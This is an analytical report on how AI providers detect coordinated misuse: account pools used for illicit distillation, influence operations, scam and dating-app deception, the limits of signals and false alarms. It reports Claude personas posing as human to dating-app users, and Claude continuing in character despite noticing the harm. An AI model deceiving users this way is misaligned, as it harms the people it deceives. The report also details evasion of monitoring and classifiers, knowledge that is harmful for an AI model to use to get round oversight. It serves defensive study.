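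Cao and colleagues also counted how many accounts SynchroTrap caught each week in its first 11 weeks. The counts for logins, app installations and photo uploads hardly changed. Those for page likes and Instagram follows fell after the first month, then levelled off at around 100,000 a week. Cao and colleagues suspect that attackers had run short of accounts or had paused to protect the ones they had. But attackers who had learned to spread out their actions would have produced the same fall. The steady counts for the other three actions are more informative, since they suggest that many attackers either couldn't adapt within 11 weeks or didn't bother.

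*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier Facebook system that looked only for fake page likes. It searched for groups of accounts that liked the same set of pages, with the likes for each page falling within a short period. Facebook's staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters and found deceit behind all of them, most often a malicious browser extension that liked pages without the user's knowledge. This is encouraging, but a sample of 22 with no errors is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%.

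### The price of spreading out

An operator can try to evade these systems by making the accounts act at different times or from different places. Beutel and colleagues calculated how this would affect a seller of fake likes. Facebook keeps its real limits secret, so they used an illustrative rule under which CopyCatch catches any 20 accounts that like the same five pages, if the likes for each page fall within a week.

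Without CopyCatch, a seller with 1,000 accounts and 100 pages to promote could deliver 100,000 likes at once. With it, all 1,000 accounts can safely like the first four pages, but only 19 can like each of the other 96. The total is 4,000 + 96 × 19, or 5,824 likes, less than 6% of the original 100,000. After that, each page can gain only about three likes a day, which is probably too slow for the seller's customers.

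This calculation assumes that the seller fills one page after another. A better plan might deliver more, and finding the best one is an unsolved problem in mathematics, so CopyCatch's rule has no useful general guarantee. Cao and colleagues prove a limit on how many accounts can use one IP address in a week without SynchroTrap linking them. But with their example of one-hour windows, the limit is a 50-digit number, far more accounts than anyone could open. The true limit may be much lower, but nobody has calculated it.

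Operators run their accounts from the same machines and addresses because these cost money, and they work in bursts because somebody wants the result by a deadline. To make the accounts harder to link, an operator would have to pay for more addresses or take longer to finish.

Mixing in unrelated activity may be easier. If A and B each add 60 actions that match nothing, their 30 matched actions are now out of 180 distinct ones, and the overlap falls from 0.5 to 0.17. SynchroTrap can partly avoid this by calculating overlap separately for each IP address, so that padding sent from elsewhere doesn't count. In *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, Hooi, Shin and colleagues designed FRAUDAR to resist such padding. On Twitter, it found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had tweets showing that they used follower-selling services.

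Shared text is probably the easiest link to break. Anthropic describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps full of AI personas that it advertised as human. The studio gave parts of the code different names in each app so that the app stores' similarity checks wouldn't link the apps.

### Account pools in illicit distillation

Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that training one model on another's answers is a common way to make smaller, cheaper models. This is legitimate when the other model's owner agrees. A developer without permission must collect a very large number of answers from a provider that is trying to prevent it, which usually means running a large pool of accounts.

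In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's accounts showed the kind of synchronisation that SynchroTrap looks for, with identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Moonshot's accounts were harder to link because the company used several types of account.

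By September 2026, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gives enough detail about four of them to calculate the usage per account.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million in a day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 in 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
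| Moonshot | 5,380 | Nearly 300,000 in 10 days | About 6 |

An account that sends 860 requests a day stands out on a chat app, but many businesses send far more through a model API. Six or 13 requests a day wouldn't stand out anywhere. A limit on each account's volume might have slowed Alibaba and Zhipu, but it would not have slowed Xiaomi or Moonshot.

Not every company could work as slowly as Moonshot. At six requests per account per day, Alibaba would have needed about 500,000 accounts on its busiest day. Speed also matters because models go out of date. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A campaign that spread its requests over a year would collect many of its answers from models that were replaced before the campaign ended.

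Alibaba's fixed prompt was another weakness, because a search for it would find every account that had sent it, even those that shared no card or address. Anthropic doesn't say whether it found any of the accounts this way. The method would have been much less useful against Moonshot, which Anthropic accuses of secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude and passing off the answers as its own model's. Different customers would have written those requests, so the wording would have varied.

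Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which relied on disposable email addresses, virtual cards and residential proxies (relays that make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes). Anthropic banned that pool, but the campaign continued because Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. A provider that finds one pool should therefore expect the operator to have another.

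The size of the campaign is also uncertain. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) describes a letter to US senators in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September report gives a count of more than 151 million between May and July. If both figures are complete, at least 122 million of those exchanges came after 5 June, an average of about 2.2 million a day, which is possible given the peak of nearly 3 million. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later linked Alibaba to earlier traffic it had missed in June.

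### Naming the organisation before acting

Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a set of suspicious proxy accounts instead of banning them one at a time. If a provider has found 500 accounts in a pool of 5,000, banning them immediately would remove a tenth of the pool and prompt the operator to change whatever the accounts had in common. If the provider waits, it can use that shared feature to find more of the pool and ban all the accounts it finds at once, but a two-week wait at Alibaba's peak rate would allow about 40 million more exchanges.

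It is easier to show that 5,000 accounts have one operator than to identify that operator. Shared payment cards and matching timing may be enough to link the accounts. To identify the operators, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says this data led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

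A match with named employees would be strong evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published the data, so outsiders can't check it. The timing is weaker evidence, since many companies might want a rival's answers in the same month. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China. None of this shows that Anthropic is wrong, but the evidence that the pools existed is stronger than the evidence about who ran each one.

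Others have made similar accusations. MeriTalk reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies issued a joint warning naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot later that month. These accusations provide some corroboration, although the agencies may have relied partly on what the companies told them.

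China's commerce ministry rejected the agencies' warning as groundless and without legal basis. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This is true of distillation in general, but it doesn't address the alleged use of false identities and stolen cards. China had already rejected a US government accusation against Moonshot in July (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*).

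TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February disclosure by publication. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when the newspaper covered the June letter.

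Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), by contrast, attributes extraction attempts to private companies and researchers around the world without naming any of them. The one campaign it describes in detail involved more than 100,000 prompts, about a 1,500th of Alibaba's total. Because the prompts covered a wide range of tasks in languages other than English, Google inferred that their purpose was to copy the model's reasoning ability in those languages.

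Google says its systems detected this campaign in real time and protected the model's reasoning. It also has defences that can make the model's answers less useful for training another model. A provider can use defences like these without knowing who the attacker is or which accounts they control. The campaign may have stayed small because Google detected it early, or its operators may never have planned anything on Alibaba's scale.

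Anthropic saw something similar when Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Claude Fable, a model with stronger safeguards on that subject. The safeguards made the attempt less effective, so Zhipu gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model.

### When links mislead

A link between two accounts usually shows that they share a supplier, who may not be the person the provider is looking for. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three companies bought access from the same proxy services. A clustering method that joins accounts through any shared link would put the three companies into one group because they share a reseller.

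Resellers also have customers with no connection to distillation. In February, Anthropic described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect. The reseller account behind the virologist's grant application was linked to a banned account farm because its operator logged in through proxies that the farm had also used.

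A reseller's innocent traffic can also be part of the scheme. Anthropic reports that MiniMax used a shell company with no obvious connection to it to set up a proxy service. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently so that MiniMax could save customers' conversations and train on them. The requests come from real users with real problems, so nothing in their text or timing would show that someone was collecting the answers. SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from data vendors. A company that buys all its transcripts needs no account pool, so it can't be detected by comparing accounts.

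Innocent users can also share an IP address and prompts without going through a reseller. A lecturer might ask 250 students to run the same 30 prompts during a one-hour class, all from the university's IP address. The group exceeds SynchroTrap's 200-account cut-off, and the overlap between any two students' requests from that address in that hour is close to 1. But if each student also sends 70 unrelated requests that week, the overlap across all their requests for the week is 30/170, or about 0.18.

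A provider that considers all of an account's activity is therefore less likely to accuse the students, but it is also easier to fool with padding. It can reduce this problem by requiring the pattern to continue for several weeks, because most operators repeat the same task, unlike most classes.

Offices cause similar false links, particularly if everyone starts work at the same time. On one day, most IP addresses used to access Facebook had fewer than 100 users, but a few had more than 100,000. Shared prompts can also mislead. If a popular coding tool adds the same long instructions to every request and each customer uses their own API key, the provider sees thousands of unconnected accounts sending identical text.

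A link is more useful when fewer unrelated accounts share it. In an invented example, a pool of 40 accounts uses a template that 4,000 other accounts also use, and pays with a card that appears on only five others. A provider that flagged every account using the template would flag 4,040 accounts and be right about 1% of them, while one that flagged every account using the card would flag 45 and be right about 89%. The template becomes useful again if the provider looks only at accounts that also share the card.

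### Grouping conversations without reading them all

Comparing accounts by what their users write raises a privacy problem, because a provider would have to examine many innocent people's conversations to find one pool of linked accounts. Anthropic's best-known early answer was Clio, described in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation without private details. Clio then groups similar summaries using embeddings, and a model describes each group. Clio drops groups that are too small, so staff see a description such as "help with job applications" but can't trace it to one person.

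Clio was mainly a way to study how people use AI, but it also helped find misuse. In one case, it revealed a network of automated accounts writing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the network was detectable because many accounts used similar prompts.

Later systems have moved closer to enforcement. Anthropic's monitoring of computer use and Sangfor's novelty score both flag activity for staff review. The online monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested is the closest to SynchroTrap because it compares requests across accounts.

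Protecting privacy in this way reduces coverage. If a provider hides every group with fewer than 50 accounts, it will never see a pool of 40 accounts. To ban anyone, its staff also have to trace a group back to particular accounts, which removes part of the protection. Grouping by subject also works better for some kinds of misuse than for others. Spammers keep writing about the same few products, but a company that wants to copy a model's general abilities will ask about everything from software to history. Its requests would be scattered over hundreds of groups, so the provider would have a better chance of linking them by their template, timing or payments.

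## Purpose, targets and evidence from outside the platform

Linking accounts can show that one operator runs them, but not what the operator wants. Fifty linked accounts that write cheerful posts might belong to an advertising agency promoting shoes or a government unit promoting a minister. In October 2025, OpenAI placed a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. To tell which, investigators look at the purpose of the work: whom it targets, what it sells, who receives the results and where they appear.

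### Why an aim should be hard to change

The top level of the Pyramid of Pain is an attacker's way of working, which the attacker can change while pursuing the same goal. But a team whose job is to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America can't do that job by praising Ukraine or by targeting audiences on another continent. Signals based on an attacker's goal should therefore stay useful longer than any others.

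The weak point in this argument is that a provider can only infer an operator's aim from traces in prompts and files, and the operator may be able to remove those traces without changing the aim.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a model about an exiled dissident in one month, and 40 of them work for a police unit that monitors dissidents. Flagging everyone who asks would catch all 40, but 99.6% of the flags would be wrong. The provider therefore flags only people who also have the model turn its answers into daily reports on a police template. This catches 36 of the 40, along with 12 journalists and academics who study such reports, so coverage is 90% and precision is 75%. Then the unit starts writing its reports with a model on its own computers. If only 4 of the 40 forget to switch, coverage falls to 10% and precision to 25%, even though the unit's aim and targets haven't changed.

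### Reports to the boss

The Russian operation behind the fake research centre in Latin America, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", left traces of this kind. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to make campaign content, although Antoniuk mentions some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

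The reports described work that OpenAI could not otherwise have seen. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) notes that they revealed details of campaigns not previously attributed to Russia. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes one such campaign in Peru, in which the operators posed as education officials and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured a nationalist whom Russian propaganda presents as a Nazi. The operators reported that some schools complied and sent photographs, and that the operation then placed stories about the events in Peruvian and Polish media.

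Reports like these are better evidence of an operation's aims than of its results, because the staff who write them have a reason to impress their superiors. OpenAI found that some reports overstated successes or credited the operators with events they had no part in, so it checked the claims against public sources and confirmed that the stories about the schools had appeared. It placed the operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads. This was the first operation at that level that OpenAI had reported disrupting.

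The exaggeration also weakens the evidence about who was responsible. Dark Clark's operators claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the Wagner Group's operations. They also asked ChatGPT about Politology repeatedly. But they may have been taking credit for other people's work here too, and OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind Dark Clark and Politology.

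Internal documents also exposed other operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese group, named "Data Center Bandwagon", that posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for high electricity prices. The group had ChatGPT edit work reports that set out its goals, invented personas and plans for backup accounts. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Anthropic describes a Russian procurement manager whose individual requests for price quotes looked mundane, but whose briefings to a director openly described routing goods through a third country to get round European trade controls.

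An operator can easily stop showing this signal by writing the reports by hand or with a model that no provider monitors. Operators will still have to report to their superiors, but ChatGPT only makes that more convenient. OpenAI has already found that a Chinese strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese models that staff run on their own machines. Operators may also have been careless with reports because they thought of them as office work, and they can now learn from OpenAI's publications that these reports can expose an operation.

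### Clues in what an operation publishes

An influence operation has to put its work where people will see it, so some of the evidence is public. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains how an investigation of AI-generated social media posts led to the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide linguistic clues that they were Russian. But they made the institute's website without ChatGPT, and an article on it called Germany's governing parties "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the usual nickname for that coalition, so the article was probably a machine translation from a Slavic language.

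OpenAI also checked 36 articles that the site attributed to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article about migration policy carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The site's main original product was an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. An operator can quickly correct a mistranslated phrase, but could not drop that index and the views behind it without abandoning the institute's purpose.

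The Iranian operation that OpenAI reported alongside Dark Clark depended on seven invented journalists. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 articles appeared under their names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. A fake journalist's name is far easier to change than a political aim, but these names lasted up to 15 months, probably because editors are more willing to publish a writer who has already been published. All or nearly all of that time was before OpenAI exposed the operation, so we can't tell from this case how long the names would last once editors knew about them.

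Public activity can also connect accounts that have nothing in common on the provider's platform. In June 2026, OpenAI described a second Chinese group, "Tech and Tariffs", whose posts criticised American trade policy. Accounts on X that reposted the group's work had also falsely claimed that somebody had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of those claims appeared to have been generated with ChatGPT, so OpenAI could not have found the connection in its own records. Accounts that reposted the group's work and accounts that made the false claims had also quoted the same unrelated post within hours of each other, and all the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025.

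One account in the network had posted images that an older Chinese operation, Nine—emdash Line, had also used. OpenAI was more cautious about this overlap and called it insufficient to establish a connection, since anyone can copy an image.

### Aims that lasted and aims that changed

A few cases support the claim that adversaries' aims last. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI recognised a year after first reporting it, and OpenAI had listed another returning operation, Storm-2035, in June 2025. A case involving the surveillance company S2T spans a longer interval. In February 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a product that S2T advertised in a leaked brochure. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account used to build a platform with closely matching capabilities, and concluded that the user was S2T or somebody working for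 it. Any account details from 2023 would probably have been useless by then, but the description of the product still helped.

Targets can also outlast particular operators. Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li" who shares censored news from China, interested Chinese operations found by both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI found one user linked to Chinese law enforcement and, separately, the Data Center Bandwagon group trying to harass Li. Anthropic found a city's cyber police unit tracking Li's account. Li's name is therefore a lasting clue, but it is imprecise because Li's many readers may ask about the same account. It is also nearly useless for telling the operations apart, like the Chinese web address service in Bianco's example.

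These cases probably make aims look more stable than they are. Investigators recognise a returning operation partly because its aims are the same. If one came back with new targets and a new message, they would probably take it for a new operation and not count it as evidence that aims change.

Operations that work for money can change political sides more freely. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that took different sides, apparently depending on who was paying. It also rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. A signal based on the agency's politics would have failed whenever it took on a client with different politics. Its practice of rewriting news for fake outlets changed less, and investigators could connect the sites because they all used the same hosting set-up.

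Scammers are similarly flexible. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and also impersonated police. It adds that organised criminals rarely keep to one type of scam. The group's lasting aim was to get money from strangers, which is too general to search for. Purpose is therefore most useful as a signal for operators with few acceptable alternatives, such as a state agency with a list of enemies.

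### Dating apps with no visible deception

A Chinese studio, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001, advertised the AI personas on its dating apps as human. The case shows why a provider may need to know how a customer uses the model's answers. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person.

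Users paid for messages and matches with coins they bought in the app. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the app seemed genuine. The other profiles were Claude personas instructed never to admit they were automated, to deflect requests for video calls, and to move each conversation through fixed stages. The studio's software also faked likes and visitors, and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot.

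None of this was apparent from a single exchange. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, where the user knows the character is artificial and wants it to stay in character. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where users mentioned serious illness or distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character.

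The studio told the app's users something different from what it told the model. A provider could look for this deception by comparing a customer's instructions to the model with the app's public description. This signal should last, because the studio can't run the same business if it tells users the truth. But the comparison works only if the provider knows which app the requests come from, and this studio sent its traffic through resellers and throwaway accounts.

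The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and its developer documents described a feature that became active only while an app store was reviewing the app. Anthropic doesn't say whether these documents, the conversations or the accounts first exposed the studio, but it says its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts from such proxy networks. So Anthropic may have needed the evidence of purpose more to understand what the accounts were doing and whom to warn than to find them.

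### Judging research by its setting

The content of a request can be just as hard to interpret in biology. Anthropic's 2026 report covers four biology cases besides the life-sciences relay platform. One is the virologist who drafted a grant application through a reseller, work that Anthropic's classifier allowed. The research was meant to show how to weaken a virus, but Anthropic points out that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

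The setting was more concerning than the text. The laboratory was associated with a state, had high-containment facilities and planned to work with live viruses, and the virologist had reached Claude through a hidden route. But scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude have to hide their location to use it, however innocent their work. A hidden location is therefore weak evidence of a harmful purpose.

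Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher worked at a credible institution but used an anonymous email service and a rented American server. The content itself was worrying, and classifiers blocked it on Anthropic's stronger models. The researcher used weaker, less protected models instead, and Anthropic judged that those models provided mostly clerical help.

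The other two cases concerned research on venoms and toxins, which can lead to medicines or weapons. Both researchers described mainly medical goals and worked on state-supported programmes. One asked Claude to keep the identities of the substances vague in progress reports. This secrecy could have been meant to hide a weapons project or to protect an unpublished discovery. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons.

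Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries, which it could do without determining what their research was for. Intent may be impossible to infer from a conversation, because users may not know the purpose of the programme they work for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of people, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive research.

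An institution's name is not enough to identify misuse either. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes that check users and institutions in advance. These checks require honest researchers to prove who they are, but investigators no longer have to infer a stranger's purpose from fragmentary evidence.

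### Tips from outside

The October 2025 phishing case shows how outside evidence can settle a question that a provider's own records leave open. With only its own records, OpenAI would have had no reason to single out the email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. The security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already described the two hacking groups whose activity overlapped with that of the banned accounts.

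OpenAI also had evidence that would still be useful if the accounts changed address. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American academics and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party, which fit the interests of Chinese intelligence. Some of their code resembled malware that the two companies had already analysed. The targets were a less precise clue than the address but a more lasting one. OpenAI doesn't say whether it noticed the address or the targets first.

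Published cases vary in how much they disclose about the original lead.

| Operation | What started the investigation | What helped show its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute | AI-generated social media posts | Copied articles and a pro-Russian index |
| Cambodian scam group | A lead from WhatsApp | Several kinds of scam |
| Propaganda on a Central African radio station | A tip from the research group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner | Pro-Russian talking points and staff contracts |
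| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI to Anthropic | Batches of 50 posts with instructions to look spontaneous |
| LKM Company's fake news sites | Existing investigations in the region | The same stories with different political slants |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Not disclosed | Internal work reports |
| Tech and Tariffs | Not disclosed | Police vocabulary and linked accounts on X |
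| Phishing group of October 2025 | Not disclosed | Targets and resemblance to known malware |
| GTG-15001 dating apps | Not disclosed | Instructions to pose as human |

Antoniuk's account of Dark Clark doesn't mention what first led OpenAI to it. Outside tips led Anthropic to two of the nine influence operations in its 2026 report, and it found the other seven through its own detections and investigations. Nine selected cases can't establish how often tips matter, but they show that providers don't depend entirely on tips.

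Outsiders can have evidence that no provider has. Lautman reports that in July 2026 All Eyes on Wagner found invoices linking ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions to a Politology coordinator in the Central African Republic, though the invoices did not establish a connection to Dark Clark. An invoice could help a provider find an account even if nothing in the account's prompts looks suspicious.

### What organisations pass on

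Organisations have a reason to share information because each sees a different part of an operation. Anthropic may see propaganda while someone is writing it, but not after it is published, when a social network can start to see it. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* says that years of detailed reporting by social platforms and independent researchers helped make the company's investigations possible.

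The information a company shares depends on who can use it. Anthropic gave Apple and Google the identities of the dating apps' publishers and details of how the apps evaded review. It told other AI companies how the studio had used their models. It published a sample of the web addresses of LKM Company's sites and the hosting identifier they have in common, which other companies can search for. It also gave governments information about some hacking and weapons cases, including an Iranian user's attempts to track American naval forces.

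Few figures have been published on how quickly tips are shared. Anthropic doesn't say when it received either of its two tips or how long it took to act on them. Galloway and colleagues found that security companies often took hours or days to share web addresses, and an account of someone's purpose takes longer to prepare and check. A tip that describes a target or a business can still be useful weeks later, but an email address may have stopped working by then.

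The legal terms governing most of these exchanges are also unclear. A prompt may reveal much more about innocent customers than a web address does, including their names, health problems or trade secrets. Privacy law and a company's own promises can therefore restrict what it shares, and competition law can make rivals wary of discussing customers. In the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries from the public because identifying the scientists could put them at risk.

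Commercial interests probably affect what companies choose to publish. In its June report, OpenAI described campaigns against data centres and against OpenAI itself, and found little sign that either had reached a real audience. The evidence may be sound, but a company has more reason to publicise a small campaign against its own industry than an equally small one about something else.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly concludes that a customer works for an intelligence service and tells three others, the customer may lose access to all four. The other three might then treat each other's bans as independent confirmation. A provider can reduce this risk by sharing its evidence and how confident it is, so the recipient can investigate before banning anyone.

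### When investigators get the purpose wrong

Investigators usually have to work out a purpose by reading prompts, comparing them with public sources and ruling out innocent explanations, which is slow. LKM Company's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards, so at least 11 weeks seem to have passed before the ban. Such a delay matters less for a news site with no readers than for a scam already taking people's money.

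Investigators may also have too little evidence to reach an answer. OpenAI found traces of real people in Israel who may have represented the Burke Institute at conferences, but couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. They might have been partners, or they might have been deceived, like the researchers whom Dark Clark hired in Latin America. In another case, a Chinese user tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. The user's aim was much clearer than the identity of their employer, and Anthropic had only low confidence in its conclusion that the user was a contractor and not a state officer.

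An operator's purpose can be hard to judge even when their activity is clear. The Kenyan operator used the same template to write fake grassroots posts about politicians and to advertise shops. Anthropic thought the political posts were plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, but didn't identify an organisation behind them.

A wrong inference is most likely when an operation adopts a cause that many people sincerely support. Data Center Bandwagon's posts linked to genuine news about electricity prices, and a local campaigner might ask ChatGPT for similar comments. The group's false American identities, prompts in Chinese and work reports set it apart. An investigator who searched only by topic would mostly find real campaigners, because there are far more of them.

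## False alarms, ordinary-looking misuse and missing records

Innocent customers vastly outnumber the people who misuse AI models, so a signal that keeps detecting the same operators for years can still be of little use. It may flag far more innocent people than anyone has time to check, or the behaviour it detects may become common. No signal helps with requests that the provider never receives or has already deleted.

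### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to people who misuse its model. A signal with 90% coverage and a 1% false positive rate would flag 900 of those accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct. If each flag took ten minutes to check, one person would need about ten years to check them all.

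Precision depends on three numbers:

precision = c × m / (c × m + f × (1 − m))

Here c is coverage, f is the false positive rate, and m is the share of accounts that misuse the model, in this case 1 in 10,000. Better coverage hardly helps, because even if the signal caught all 1,000 misusing accounts, precision would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one innocent account in 11,000.

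A test that is 99% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Many people overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the idea to software that looks for break-ins on a computer network. Its example is a small site with one security officer and 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000 raises about 100 false alarms a day, so at best 2% of its alarms are real. Even a detector that catches every break-in needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

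Axelsson expected the officer to start ignoring the alarms. The evidence for this was weaker than the arithmetic, because nobody had run experiments on security staff. Axelsson relied instead on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. AI providers can now have a model check flags before a person does, so the number of alarms matters less than it did in 2000. But that model also makes mistakes, and it may make the same ones as the system that raised the flags.

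### Combining signals

Suppose the provider acts only on accounts that show two signals, each with 90% coverage and a 1% false positive rate. If the signals are independent, 810 of the 1,000 misusing accounts show both, along with about 1,000 innocent ones. Precision rises from under 1% to about 45%, and the provider catches only 90 fewer misusing accounts than it would with one signal. Requiring a third independent signal of the same quality would leave 729 misusing accounts and about ten innocent ones.

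Real signals are rarely independent, because one innocent circumstance can trigger several. Someone who cares about privacy may use a VPN, a random-looking email address and a virtual card. A security tester may trigger both a malware classifier and a check for lateral movement. If 30% of the innocent accounts that show the first signal also show the second, instead of 1%, there are about 30,000 false alarms and precision is only 2.6%.

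Two signals work best together when innocent people trigger them for unrelated reasons. A disputed card payment and a match with a known prompt template are a better pair than two classifiers trained on the same examples. Repeated flags from one signal add less evidence than they seem to, since a customer who analyses malware for a living may trigger the same classifier every day, but they still add some. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all.

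Requiring two signals also makes evasion easier, because an operator only has to get rid of one. If one signal stays useful for a week and the other for a year, the combination stays useful for about a week. A provider that acted on either signal alone would avoid this problem and catch 990 of the 1,000 misusing accounts, but it would also flag about 200,000 innocent ones. It could instead respond mildly to a single signal, such as with an identity check, and require both signals for a ban.

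### Dual use and verified access

Some innocent people are hard to tell from adversaries because they do the same work, a problem known as dual use. An authorised tester breaks into a network and moves from machine to machine, just as an intruder would. A biologist developing a vaccine may need to know how a virus escapes the immune system, as might someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. If their requests are identical, even a better classifier can't separate them, because they differ only in permission or intent, which a prompt rarely proves.

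A record of legitimate work doesn't rule out misuse. Companies pay "bug bounties" to people who report security flaws. Anthropic describes a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted.

Providers have responded with verified-access programmes, which give vetted customers fewer refusals on sensitive work. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. In April 2026, OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. Individuals must pass a government ID check. Since September, they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey,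 a credential tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. OpenAI intends Daybreak Blue for work such as malware analysis and incident response, and Daybreak Red for vulnerability research and authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. Approved users must still turn on reduced refusals for each request, and they may not resell access or pass it to their own customers.

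Anthropic uses a similar approach. Guru and colleagues explain that the company routes riskier dual-use security work through its Cyber Verification Program. It also offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and as Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to approved partners.

These programmes can also improve signals about the users who don't join. In an invented example, 10,000 honest testers and 100 intruders ask for help with lateral movement, so about 1% of them are intruders. If 9,000 of the testers join a verified programme and the provider judges them separately, intruders make up about 9% of the rest. That is still far too low to justify a ban, but the provider has only a tenth as many honest testers to check. The gain depends on how many honest testers join. If only half do, intruders make up about 2% of the rest.

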